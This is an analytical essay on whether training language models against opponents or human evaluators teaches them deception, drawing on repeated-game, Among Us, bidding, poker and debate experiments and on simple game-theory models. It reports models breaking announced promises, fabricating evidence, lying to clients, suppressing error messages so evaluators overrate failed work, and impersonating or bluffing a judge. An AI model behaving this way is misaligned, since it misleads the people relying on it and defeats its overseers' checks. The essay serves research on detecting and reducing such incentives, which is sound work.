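In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021), Ngo argued that people have skills and motives that would be dangerous in an AGI, including deception, manipulation and a desire for power. He thought it plausible that many of these traits evolved because people competed with each other, and that training AI systems among other agents could produce the same traits. He expected systems trained on limited tasks, such as answering questions, to be safer and less likely to pursue their own goals.

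This is close to a claim about marginal risk, because it compares training with other agents to training without them. Ngo did not present it as settled, and wrote that he didn't believe all eight claims as stated. Another of the eight was that multi-agent training makes new safety techniques possible, such as teaching agents the norms of a group.

A commenter who otherwise found the post convincing pointed out that honesty had also evolved through interaction among many agents. The commenter wasn't sure whether having human judges reward a system for its answers would make it more or less deceptive, but leaned toward optimism.

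A critic replied that honesty evolved because groups benefited when their members could make believable commitments, or when lying hurt the liar. A single AI that learns from human judges faces no such pressure, because from its point of view the humans hardly change. The first reader answered that this supported the original point: if honesty needs many agents, training among many agents might produce it. The critic agreed that the pressure could exist there but thought it depended on fragile conditions. The critic expected deception to beat honesty when an AI deals with humans, and probably also when it deals with other AIs, unless something in the training made whole groups succeed or fail together.

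To explain what that something might be, the critic quoted the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who described a rare gene that makes its carrier jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one-in-ten risk of death. If the child is the carrier's own, it has an even chance of carrying the gene too. Ten such rescues then save five copies on average and lose one, so the gene spreads. For a nephew or grandchild, the ratio falls to two and a half to one, and for more distant relatives the gene is more likely to die out.

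Haldane's calculation favors helping a relative only if the relative can gain more than the helper loses. In a zero-sum game the gains and losses always cancel, so kinship gives a player no reason to help its opponent, even in self-play, where both players are the same network. The evolutionary case for honesty therefore covers training in which agents can profit together, but not zero-sum games, where their interests conflict most.

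The two commenters also left open whether AIs that evolved to be honest with one another would still be dishonest with humans, who would be outside the group. Another comment on the post raised a related worry, that people have a fairly clear idea of what it means to manipulate a human but may not recognize when AIs manipulate each other. Overseers could then miss the behavior while the model was learning it.

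### Promises in repeated games

An experiment on repeated games gives both commenters some support. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put groups of five language-model agents through ten rounds of games in which each player's interests partly conflict with the group's. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then chose its real action. It then scored the other agents for trustworthiness and saw those scores before writing its next plan. The agents were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. They weren't trained for the experiment, so they could learn only from the text they carried from round to round.

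How often the agents acted against what they had announced depended heavily on the game. Claude never did so in a game where everyone's reward depends on the player who works least, while Llama did so 98.6% of the time in a game about whether to go to a bar that might be crowded. Where agents broke their word most often, their private plans already contained more than 90% of the breaches. The prompts told agents to maximize their own outcome, so these rates don't measure how often the models would break their word without that instruction.

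In several games, the agents became more honest with practice. In one, players split a restaurant bill evenly, which tempts each of them to order the expensive dish. Five Claude agents all broke their word in the first round, but the rate fell to 6% in the second and then stayed between 12 and 28%. In a game about contributing to a shared pot, GPT-5.2 went from deceiving almost every time to 1% of the time by the ninth round. Sometimes agents became less honest instead. When one player had to take a loss on everyone's behalf, GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 10% of the time at first and about a third of the time from the fifth round on.

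Whether agents do what they announce doesn't always determine whether the group benefits. Five Llama agents in the restaurant game said they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left all of them better off than if they had kept their word. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both at first promised to order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish. Their trust in each other rose, but they earned exactly as much as before because they were still making the selfish choice.

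The clearest case of belief exploitation came when different models played together. Llama tended to take other players' announcements as promises. One Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 points per round in the restaurant game, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Shi and colleagues found that it widened slightly when Llama spoke last and so heard more announcements before choosing. Repeated play did not restore honesty in this pairing, perhaps because Llama never stopped believing the announcements.

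These results support the idea that the incentives in a game affect how honest an agent is. They don't isolate the effect of competition, because the study didn't test any game both with and without conflicting interests. In the game with the least conflict, the one about the least hard-working player, Claude broke none of its announcements and GPT-5.2 broke relatively few. But Llama kept its word most often in a fishing game where each player gains by taking more than its share. The study also didn't train the models, so it can't show whether training on such games would have a lasting effect on their honesty.

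### Training on other players' beliefs

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) did change a model's weights, training it on a text version of the game Among Us. Four crewmates move between rooms and complete tasks, and one imposter tries to kill them. The crewmates don't know who the imposter is. When someone reports a body, each surviving player speaks twice and then votes on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they eject the imposter or finish their tasks.

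The researchers trained a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Besides rewarding it for winning, they rewarded each message according to its effect on the listeners. Before and after every message, they recorded the probability that each living crewmate assigned to the true imposter, and added these up to get a total, B. A crewmate who spoke earned

reward = B after the message − B before the message.

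The imposter earned the same quantity with the sign reversed. For example, if three living crewmates give the true imposter probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 (invented numbers), the total is 0.9. A crewmate whose message raises the total to 1.5 earns 0.6, and an imposter whose message lowers it to 0.5 earns 0.4. This directly rewards belief exploitation, because the imposter gains exactly as much as the listeners' belief in the truth declines.

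The trained imposters copied the way crewmates talked and answered accusations by accusing someone else. Crewmates who had not seen the murder sometimes believed them. The conflict-of-interest argument predicts this behavior, but the untrained model also did some of it when it played the imposter against strong crewmates. Sarkar and colleagues describe these tactics without counting them, so it is hard to tell how much the training increased their use.

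The crewmates' behavior fits the argument less well. They shared an interest with their listeners, yet they often made up evidence against the real imposter because it persuaded the others. Their reward for speaking depended only on whether listeners reached the right conclusion, not on whether the reasons they gave were true. So models can learn to fabricate evidence even when speaker and listener have no conflict of interest. People who think competition adds little could argue that training on human approval would teach the same habit, since it also rewards being convincing.

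Problems during training are evidence for the adaptation argument. When all the crewmates trained together against an imposter that did not learn, they sometimes settled on staying silent in discussions and voting out whoever spoke. This won nearly every game at that stage, but an imposter who knew about it could have beaten it by keeping quiet. The researchers had to stop one crewmate from learning, so that the others couldn't rely on a private convention, and then have imposters and crewmates take turns training against each other's earlier versions.

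After a few rounds of competitive training, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51 and 56%, depending on the run. Imposters trained specifically to beat them could not disrupt their discussions. The training had also made the crewmates harder to fool, so it taught detection as well as deception. Whether a model becomes more deceptive or more perceptive may depend on which roles the model plays and how often.

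When the model was rewarded only for winning and completing tasks, it lost its ability to identify the imposter, voted more or less at random, and won about half as often as the model with the full set of rewards. Most of the improvement came from training crewmates to name the imposter correctly, and the extra reward for persuasive messages added little. At this scale, then, the model learned little about discussion from competition alone. The imposters learned to mislead under a reward designed for that purpose, which ordinary competitive training need not include. The experiment also lacked a comparison with the same model trained without an opponent.

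### Does deceiving the other side pay?

If deception doesn't help a model win, competition won't select for it, however sharply the players' interests conflict.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) suggests that deception helps agents win. The researchers built a Bidding Arena, in which two agents compete for a client's contract in 50 business scenarios. Each agent has a private profile of its true abilities, costs and timelines. The client chooses after reading only what the agents say. An auditor that can see the profiles then counts the false claims. GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor.

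After a session, each bidder reviewed what had happened and rewrote its strategy once, in text, without any change to its weights. The table gives Ying and colleagues' results when the instructions did not mention deception.

| Bidder | Contracts won, before → after | Turns with deceptive content, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% → 44% | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% → 20% | 40% → 60% |
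| Kimi-K2 | 2% → 32% | 44% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 64% → 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% → 36% | 54% → 70% |

The agents' abilities had not changed, so the extra contracts came from what they said. They also seem to have known they were deceiving. In their written reflections, Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%. Agents that had revised freely, when asked afterwards, recognized all the false statements the auditor had found. This looks more like belief exploitation than a habit that happens to mislead.

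But the agents were already lying before they revised anything, with every model making at least one false claim in 84% or more of its sessions. Revision raised that figure only to between 90 and 98%, and mainly increased how much of the conversation was deceptive. These were commercial models that had already been through ordinary post-training, so defenders of the first position can reasonably say that the willingness to deceive was there from the start.

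More deception didn't reliably bring more contracts, either. DeepSeek had the largest increase in its share of deceptive turns but the smallest increase in win rate. Before agents revised their strategies, telling them they were allowed to deceive made them lie more but hardly changed how often they won. The revised strategies must have improved in other ways too, perhaps by matching the pitch more closely to the client's request.

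Ying and colleagues argue that agents drifted toward deception even though honest strategies could have won. Their evidence is a group of agents that they guided toward honesty, some of which won very often, with Gemini winning every contract. In that group, the share of deceptive turns fell to about 40%, but for Gemini and Kimi the number of deceptive claims per session rose to more than five, compared with fewer than four for agents that revised freely. The researchers interpret the rise as greater rhetorical effort. But they define the measure as a count of false claims, so these winners were hardly honest, and the experiment doesn't establish how well a truthful bidder would have done.

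Deceptive strategies also carried over better to new contracts. The researchers took strategies that agents had developed in one scenario and tried them in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won all nine with strategies from the group guided toward deception, while Qwen's honesty-guided strategy won about six. This is the closest the study comes to showing that deception becomes a general skill, as the adaptation argument predicts, though a difference of about three contracts is small.

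The study doesn't show how much of this the rival caused, because its main comparisons always include one. The bidders mostly misled the client, an evaluator who wants to choose well. A single agent seeking the same client's approval might have learned to exaggerate just as much. To find out, researchers would have to run the scenarios again with one bidder and a client who can turn it down.

A much larger set of games points the other way. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, had agents built on Llama 3.2 play 1,100 games of Among Us, with four to eight players and varying numbers of imposters. They did no training, and every game had opposing sides. They used Gemini to sort deceptive remarks into outright falsehoods, concealment and equivocation, which is misleading vagueness that isn't quite false. An imposter equivocates, for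 example, by saying that it was near the storage room but didn't really see what happened.

Equivocation made up 91.2% of the deceptive remarks, while outright falsehoods made up only 2.2%. Agents equivocated more in games with more ejections, where suspicion was presumably higher. None of the three kinds of deception predicted who won. Imposters won more often than crewmates, but Milkowski and Weninger attribute this mainly to the game's structure, in which the crew has to coordinate a majority vote and the imposters only have to avoid one.

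If the same were true during training, a reward for winning would do little to make a model deceive more. That fits what happened to Sarkar and colleagues' model when it trained on wins alone. The finding is weaker evidence about a model with a lot of practice, because beginners' lies may fail only because they are unconvincing. The classification is also uncertain. The researchers applied it to crewmates too, and a crewmate may be vague because it saw nothing.

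Milkowski and Weninger suggest that human-feedback training explains the preference for vagueness. Raters penalize obvious falsehoods but often accept hedging, so a model learns to evade rather than lie outright. If opponents vote out imposters who give vague denials, competitive training could reward the falsehoods that human feedback had discouraged. Sarkar and colleagues' trained players did invent evidence, but they came from a different model that had not been through the same kind of feedback training. The players who invented evidence were also trying to convince others of the truth.

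## Are predicting a verdict and exploiting a belief different targets?

A report that fools an evaluator and a bluff that fools an opponent both earn reward because somebody lacks information. If competition trains something different, the two kinds of reward must still favor different behavior. We can use mathematical models simple enough to solve by hand to find out when they do. In each model, we work out which behavior earns the most reward, then check whether that behavior depends on anyone's false belief.

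### What an evaluator rewards when part of the work is hidden

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyzed human-feedback training under partial observability. In their model, the agent sees everything that happens on a computer, but the evaluator sees only a log. From the log, she forms a belief about what probably happened and calculates the expected return, which is the total reward she expects for the whole episode. When she compares two episodes, she tends to prefer the one with the higher expected return. Her choices follow the same formula that developers use to fit reward models, with her expected returns in place of the reward model's scores.

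Standard RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything. Lang and colleagues proved that, given unlimited comparisons and a log that depends only on what happened, training then favors the policy with the highest return in the evaluator's eyes. Her estimate can be wrong in two directions:

believed return = true return + overestimation − underestimation.

A policy's overestimation is how much better its episodes look than they were, averaged over all episodes, with those that don't look better counted as zero. Underestimation is the same measure for episodes that look worse than they were.

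Two definitions compare a policy with a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if evaluators overestimate its return by more than they overestimate the reference policy's, and also believe its return is higher. It shows overjustification if evaluators underestimate its return by less but its true return is lower, so it gives up real value to be underestimated less. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting on the details of last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

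Their main theorem is that if the policy that training favors is not the best one by true return, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the best one. The favored policy looks at least as good as the best one but is actually worse, so the gap between its believed and true returns is larger. That gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation must have gone up, underestimation must have gone down, or both.

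Predicting a verdict is different from exploiting a belief, because an overjustifying agent earns its reward by correcting the evaluator's beliefs. But rewarding good verdicts also rewards belief exploitation wherever a false belief is the easiest way to get one. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to install two packages, and the log shows nothing when the second installation succeeds. If the evaluator distrusts silence, training can favor a long, detailed log that she doesn't want to read. If she readily takes silence for success, training favors skipping the second installation, which exploits her assumption without telling a lie.

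Misleading the evaluator and doing poor work can also occur separately. Lang and colleagues constructed one case in which training favors the best available action even though that action looks better than it is, and another in which training favors an inferior action that looks worse than it is. An evaluator who discovers that she has overrated a model therefore can't conclude that a better policy was available.

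### An agent that hides its errors

Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0. An honest agent succeeds 60% of the time and leaves its error messages in the log. Another agent succeeds 50% of the time but suppresses all its error messages, so its log is always clean. The evaluator believes that an installation has a 90% chance of having succeeded if its log is clean, and that it failed if the log contains an error. These invented numbers give the following averages.

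| | Honest agent | Hiding agent |
|---|---|---|
| True return | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Overestimation | 0 | 0.45 |
| Underestimation | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Believed return | 0.54 | 0.90 |

The honest agent produces a clean log in 60% of episodes, and the evaluator scores each of those at 0.9, for an average of 0.54. The hiding agent earns 0.9 every time. Training therefore favors the hiding agent even though it does worse work, which is deceptive inflation. The hiding agent also meets the definition of overjustification, but only because it has fewer successes for the evaluator to undervalue, so that label is not very informative here.

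The calculation does not require the hiding agent to represent the evaluator or her beliefs. The agent might simply have a habit of running every command with an option that discards error messages. Training would reward this habit as much as a deliberate plan to deceive. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues did not distinguish between these two explanations either.

If the evaluator could see everything, the believed returns would equal the true ones, and the honest agent would win by 0.60 to 0.50. If she instead inspected the computer itself in randomly chosen episodes and relied on the log in the rest, she would have to inspect more than 78% of episodes for the honest agent to earn more. If she also subtracted 4 points for every hidden failure she found, inspecting about 15% would be enough.

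Suspicion can also help, but only if the evaluator thinks that hiding a failure is worse than admitting one. Lang and colleagues worked this out for an agent that installs graphics software. A failure in plain view costs 5 points, and a hidden one costs 5 + r. If the log is silent, the evaluator thinks there is a probability p that the agent hid a failure and otherwise assumes that it never tried, which costs nothing. Silence therefore costs the agent p(5 + r) in her eyes. Hiding beats admitting the failure whenever

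p < 5 / (5 + r).

With r equal to 1, the threshold is about 83%, so an evaluator who is 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure would still train the agent to conceal failures. With r equal to 0, any evaluator who is less than certain would do the same. When Lang and colleagues ran the training in a small simulation, the agent's behavior changed exactly where the formula predicted.

### A poker game with one bet

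An equally simple game shows what competition rewards. The pot holds 1 chip. The bettor is equally likely to have a winning or a losing hand, and the other player, the caller, doesn't know which. The bettor can check or bet 1 chip. After a check, the stronger hand takes the pot. After a bet, the caller either folds, which gives the bettor the pot, or puts in 1 chip to see the cards.

A bet with a winning hand earns 1 chip if the caller folds and 2 if he calls. A bluff, which is a bet with a losing hand, earns 1 chip if he folds and loses 1 if he calls. Suppose the bettor bets every winning hand and a share b of the losing ones, and the caller calls with probability c. The bettor's average earnings are

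½(1 + c) + ½b(1 − 2c).

If the bettor bluffs with half of the losing hands, c drops out of the formula and the bettor earns 0.75 chips whatever the caller does. No other strategy guarantees as much. Game theorists call this strategy unexploitable. The table gives the bettor's earnings for different amounts of bluffing.

| Caller calls | Never bluff | Bluff half the losing hands | Always bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
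| 30% of bets | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 50% of bets | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 70% of bets | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 100% of bets | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

If both players could see the cards, the bettor would win the pot with the good hands and nothing with the bad ones, for an average of 0.5 chips. Unexploitable play therefore earns an extra quarter of a chip because the caller doesn't know which hand the bettor holds. The caller can lose that quarter of a chip without making a mistake, even if he knows the odds. When he faces a bet, the bettor has a good hand two times in three, and calling risks 1 chip to win 2, so calling and folding are equally good.

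To play this way, the bettor only needs to bet every winning hand and flip a coin to decide whether to bet a losing one. This rule uses no information about the caller. A model that learned it through self-play would benefit from its opponent's ignorance, much as the hiding agent benefits from the evaluator's ignorance, and neither would have to represent another mind. This is evidence against the view that competition necessarily trains a model to work out what others believe.

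Modeling a particular caller helps only if he makes mistakes. If he calls 30% of bets, always bluffing earns 0.85, which is 0.10 more than the unexploitable rule earns, but if he calls half the time, knowing his habits adds nothing.

Modeling opponents can be more valuable when they vary. Suppose half the callers call 30% of bets and the other half call 70%. On average they call half the time, so any fixed amount of bluffing earns 0.75. But a bettor who can tell the two groups apart, perhaps from earlier hands, can earn 0.85 by always bluffing against the first and never against the second. Training would then reward a model for working out which kind of caller it faces.

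An experiment on language models fits this account. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, had three Claude agents play poker against each other for 100 hands at a time. The researchers did not train the agents. They varied whether agents could keep notes between hands and whether agents received advice on poker strategy, and ran each of the four combinations five times.

Agents made simple bluffs in 14 to 25% of hands, whether or not they kept notes. But only agents that kept notes bluffed based on a prediction that a particular opponent would fold. They did so in 18.2% of hands with the strategy advice and 11.6% without it. One agent noted that an opponent tended to fold under pressure late in a hand, and then raised three times with a weak hand until that opponent folded. Among the agents with advice, those with notes followed a standard cautious-but-aggressive style 67% of the time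 in their opening moves, compared with 79% for those without notes.

The method may partly explain the contrast in bluffing. Agents in the other group were told not to write notes, and notes were the main evidence that an agent had a model of its opponent. The notes also weren't very accurate, as only 55.4% of the labels agents gave their opponents pointed in the right direction, which is not clearly better than chance. All three players were copies of the same model, so they may have had few stable differences to find. Still, the experiment shows that language models can bluff without modeling a particular opponent, and that they start to model opponents when they can carry information between hands.

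### Deception without a picture of the deceived

Whether the hiding agent or the coin-flipping bettor deceives anyone depends on the definition of deception. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines deception by its effects. Under this definition, a signal is deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief that differs from the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the sender gains or could gain from the action. The sender doesn't have to intend this. The definition suits a trained network, whose intentions are hard to establish, but it still refers to what the sender believes. An agent that discards its error messages automatically may have no belief about whether the installation worked.

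In contrast, the economist Joel Sobel defines deception partly by the sender's expectations. In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019), a message is deceptive if, given how the sender expects the receiver to interpret it, another available message would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. A lie requires only that the sender says something she believes to be false. Sellers who exaggerate are lying, but they deceive nobody if every buyer discounts what they say.

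Under Sobel's formula, a poker bluff is deceptive even if the caller knows the exact odds. If the bettor had checked, the caller would have known the bettor had a losing hand. After the bet, the caller thinks a winning hand is twice as likely as a losing one. His beliefs are right on average over all the bets he faces but misleading about this one. A player can therefore exploit the beliefs of an opponent who understands the game but has incomplete information.

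Sobel calls behavior that the sender would change if the receiver knew the truth a "charade", and a charade that also deceives a "bluff". An agent that writes a long log only because the evaluator distrusts silence is performing a charade without deceiving her, while the hiding agent is bluffing. The same distinction therefore appears in research on both games and human feedback, and does not separate the two.

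The effects of a model's behavior matter most for measuring past harm, but the internal cause of that behavior matters more for predicting what the model will do next. Only a model that represents what the evaluator knows is likely to look for something else to hide once the evaluator can see its errors.

### When words are free

A poker player loses a chip when a bluff fails, but most statements carry no penalty for the speaker. Economists call messages "cheap talk" when they carry no penalty and cannot be checked. In theory, cheap talk achieves nothing in pure competition, even though one might expect it to deceive most there.

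Suppose poker players could announce their hands before betting, and announcing a king made opponents fold more often. Everyone with a bad hand would then announce a king too, and opponents would learn nothing from the announcement. The same argument works for any two players with completely opposed interests. Talk can't leave the listener worse off than silence, because the listener can ignore it, or better off, because the speaker can say the same things whatever the truth is. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, messages that are free to send therefore carry no information the listener can use, and a listener who ignores them can't be deceived by them.

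Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled communication between a sender and a receiver whose interests partly agree. The sender knows a number that the receiver doesn't, and the receiver chooses an action based on what the sender says. The sender always wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver would choose with full information. In equilibrium, the sender effectively reveals only which of several intervals the number lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

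For example, an agent might report the quality of its work on a scale from 0 to 100, where every value is equally likely. The evaluator does best when the score matches the quality, and the agent does best when the score is 10 points higher. Both lose disproportionately more from larger misses. Exact reporting can't be an equilibrium, because the agent would add 10 points and the evaluator would learn to subtract them. The most informative equilibrium has only two messages, "below 30" and "30 or above", and the evaluator responds with scores of 15 and 65. An agent whose work is worth exactly 30 does best with a score of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either message.

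Suppose the work is worth 35. The agent reports "30 or above", which is true, and receives 65. The evaluator misses by 30 points, but would have missed by only 20 had the agent sent the other message. In Sobel's terms, the true report is damaging, because a different message would have led her to a better decision. She still has good reason to listen, since over all possible qualities the reports cut her average squared error by more than half, and the agent can mislead her in this case because its reports are usually worth believing.

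The size of the conflict of interest determines how much the agent can communicate. If the agent wanted only 2 extra points, its reports could distinguish up to five intervals. If it wanted 25 or more, its reports would be worthless, and the evaluator would give everything a 50. A larger conflict therefore strengthens the agent's reason to mislead, but also makes the evaluator less likely to rely on its reports.

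This complicates the claim that opponents teach deception and evaluators teach honesty. An evaluator who relies on a model's reports is easier to mislead with words than an opponent who ignores them. But many games used in competitive training are not purely adversarial. In Among Us, for example, most of the players a crewmate hears from are on the crewmate's side. Sobel discusses a similar model, in which some senders share the receiver's interests, others exaggerate, and the receiver can't tell them apart. There are more opportunities to deceive in that mixture than when everyone exaggerates, presumably because the honest senders give the others some credibility.

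Real players also make mistakes that the equilibrium excludes. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) starts from the Allies' decision in 1944 to feint at Calais and land in Normandy. Some players in its model are not fully rational, and in some of the leading cases, rational players exploit them with messages that don't directly affect payoffs, without being fooled themselves. Language models can also be too trusting. In the restaurant game, Llama kept acting as if the Claude agents' announcements were true. Competition can therefore reward lying in words, as long as some opponents keep believing what they are told.

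### When the other side learns

In the installation example, retraining the evaluator fails to fix the mistake that the policy exploits. Suppose the developers find that the hiding agent's clean logs mean success only half the time, and the evaluator lowers her belief from 90% to 50%. She now estimates the hiding agent's average return correctly, at 0.50. But she would apply the same 50% to an honest agent's clean logs and estimate its return at only 0.30, so an agent that hides errors would still score higher.

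She needs to know which agent wrote the log. An honest agent never hides a failure, so its clean log always means success. If she knew which agent wrote each log, she would credit the honest agent with 0.60 and the hiding agent with 0.50, so the honest agent would score higher. Lang and colleagues proved more generally that if an evaluator knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly about its environment, then believed and true returns are equal. They call these assumptions unrealistic, and ordinary raters don't come close to meeting them.

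The developers could instead correct the training algorithm by giving it an account of what the evaluator can see and what she tends to infer. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases in which standard RLHF chose the wrong policy. The corrected method chose the right one in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the remaining case, a successful installation looked the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so even with a perfect account of her beliefs, the algorithm couldn't determine from her choices whether she valued the two differently.

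Unlike fixed opponents, opponents that learn can reduce the gain from exploiting them. Suppose the bettor always bluffs against the caller who calls 30% of bets. If the caller learns to call every time, the bettor's earnings fall from 0.85 to 0.50. The bettor can then stop bluffing and earn 1.00, until the caller starts folding again. As each player's mistakes become smaller, the gain from exploiting them shrinks, and it disappears once the caller calls exactly half the time.

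The argument that adapting opponents teach a general skill at manipulating beliefs therefore holds only under a further condition. A bettor that shifts from always bluffing to never bluffing over thousands of training steps may follow only a simple habit at any point, because the training algorithm adapts by replacing one habit with another. The network itself has to model its opponents only if they differ or change faster than training can follow, and if its observations help identify which kind it is facing. Repeated hands against unfamiliar players meet that condition, but single hands against a recent copy of the same network hardly do.

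Human-feedback training can also meet this condition, as it did when Williams and colleagues' model learned to single out the few users who rewarded harmful encouragement. That experiment has the same structure as the game with two kinds of caller, except that it has no opponent. Training on feedback from anonymous paid raters mostly lacks that structure.

### Where the distinction holds

Predicting a verdict and exploiting a belief differ most when the evaluator can see everything that matters. If a program checks a model's sums against the correct answers, the model gains nothing from a false belief, however well it predicts the verdict. Adding poker, with its hidden cards, to that training would reward the model for the first time for exploiting what someone else doesn't know. Adding tic-tac-toe instead would do this much less, because both players can see the whole board.

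Predicting a verdict and exploiting a belief stop being different targets when an evaluator sees only part of the work and treats every model's output alike. Exploiting the evaluator's beliefs is then one way to get a good verdict, and it can be the most effective way. This is often the case in long software tasks, where the evaluator reads a summary of work that took hours. Competition adds no new kind of incentive in these cases, but it can make opportunities to exploit the evaluator's beliefs more frequent and more varied.

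Some competition can even reduce manipulation by giving the evaluator information she lacked. In the installation example, a rival rewarded for pointing out suppressed errors would weaken the incentive to hide them. This is the hope behind debate training, where two models argue opposite sides before a judge. But the rival would need access to those errors, and the judge would need to be able to verify its accusations, because otherwise the rival could be rewarded for inventing errors.

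## What experiments show when an opponent is added

Several teams have trained models against some kind of opponent. Their results differ a lot, and much of the difference comes from who judges the winner and how much the judge can see.

### An opponent in front of the same judge

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained some models to persuade a judge while an opponent argued the other side, and others to persuade it unopposed. Each question was about a short story and had two possible answers. The models could read the whole story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. This is close to the experiment missing from the dispute over Wen and colleagues' results, except that the judge was another language model.

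In a debate, two copies of one model defended opposite answers. Each wrote an opening speech, read the other's, and wrote a second speech. The judge then read all four speeches and gave its confidence in each answer. In consultancy, the version without an opponent, one model wrote two speeches for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Arnesen and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case form of human-feedback training.

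The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo to act as the judge, using people's verdicts in earlier debates and consultancies. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, which would have made consultancy too easy to exploit. The debaters and consultants both started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. At each turn the model wrote two versions of its speech, and training favored whichever left the judge more confident in the model's side. The judge stayed fixed, and training gave no reward for being on the correct side.

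The judge picked the right answer 4 percentage points more often when two copies of the fully trained debater argued than when two copies of the starting model did. Consultancy training produced no such gain, even though the judge sided with the consultants more often, rising from 36% of the time at the start of training to about 50% at the end.

The consultancy result is worse than the unchanged accuracy suggests. Consultants defend the wrong answer half the time, so the judge's accuracy is the average of how often it accepts right answers and how often it rejects wrong ones. If it sides with consultants 14 points more often and its accuracy doesn't change, it must be accepting wrong answers about 14 points more often too. Training consultants for a judge's approval therefore made this judge easier to mislead without any opponent, as the first position predicts.

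To find out why debate did better, Arnesen and colleagues tried two other ways of judging the consultants. In "double consultancy", the judge read one consultant's case for each answer side by side, but neither consultant had seen the other's speeches. The judge's accuracy, averaged over all stages of training, was as follows.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
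| Two consultants, judged separately and then combined | 72% |
| Two consultants side by side (double consultancy) | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

The judge was nine points more accurate with a debate than with one consultant, and hearing both sides accounts for seven of those points. Replying to the opponent seems to have mattered little, since the judge was just as accurate when each debater gave only one speech. But double consultancy, in which the judge hears a consultant for each side, is only a way of evaluating models that trained alone. The judge's accuracy with it didn't rise as the consultants improved, whereas debaters became more useful to the judge with training.

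Their speeches changed in ways that may explain this. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as the starting model, while the consultants tended to quote less and repeated nearly all of their quotations in the second speech. The debaters that did best with the training judge also did best with GPT-4o, which they had never trained against (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for consultants was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the training judge's quirks.

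Arguments that work on unfamiliar judges could help an overseer or mislead one. The debater spent half its training defending wrong answers. The experiment measured the judge's accuracy only when an equally skilled opponent argued against the debater, so it didn't test how often a trained debater could mislead someone who heard only one side.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied the effect of adding an opponent when a model is trained on feedback from an AI judge. They trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the single-player version, the model wrote a solution as "Alice" and earned a reward, r, equal to the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted it. In the debate version, the same network also played "Bob",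 who criticized the solution before the judge voted and earned 1 − r. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

Without Bob, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, although her reward kept rising. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and Alice's peak without Bob.

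The single-player model had learned to add commentary to its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included such commentary, and by 60% almost all did. In debate, Alice didn't end up doing this. The opponent therefore reduced her exploitation of the judge, which is evidence that competition can lower the risk. Some of the difference may have come from slower training, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and only half of each batch trained Alice.

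Bob's behavior was less reassuring. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions and often did early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded anything. In preliminary runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob relied mostly on bluffs, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players.

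In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded Bob for classifying solutions correctly, and he learned to do it well, so an inability to recognize correct solutions doesn't explain his bluffing. When they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. In the main experiment, his reward depended only on making Alice lose. The same network learned to solve problems as Alice and to bluff as Bob, and Alice's final accuracy gives no evidence about whether it would bluff in other conversations.

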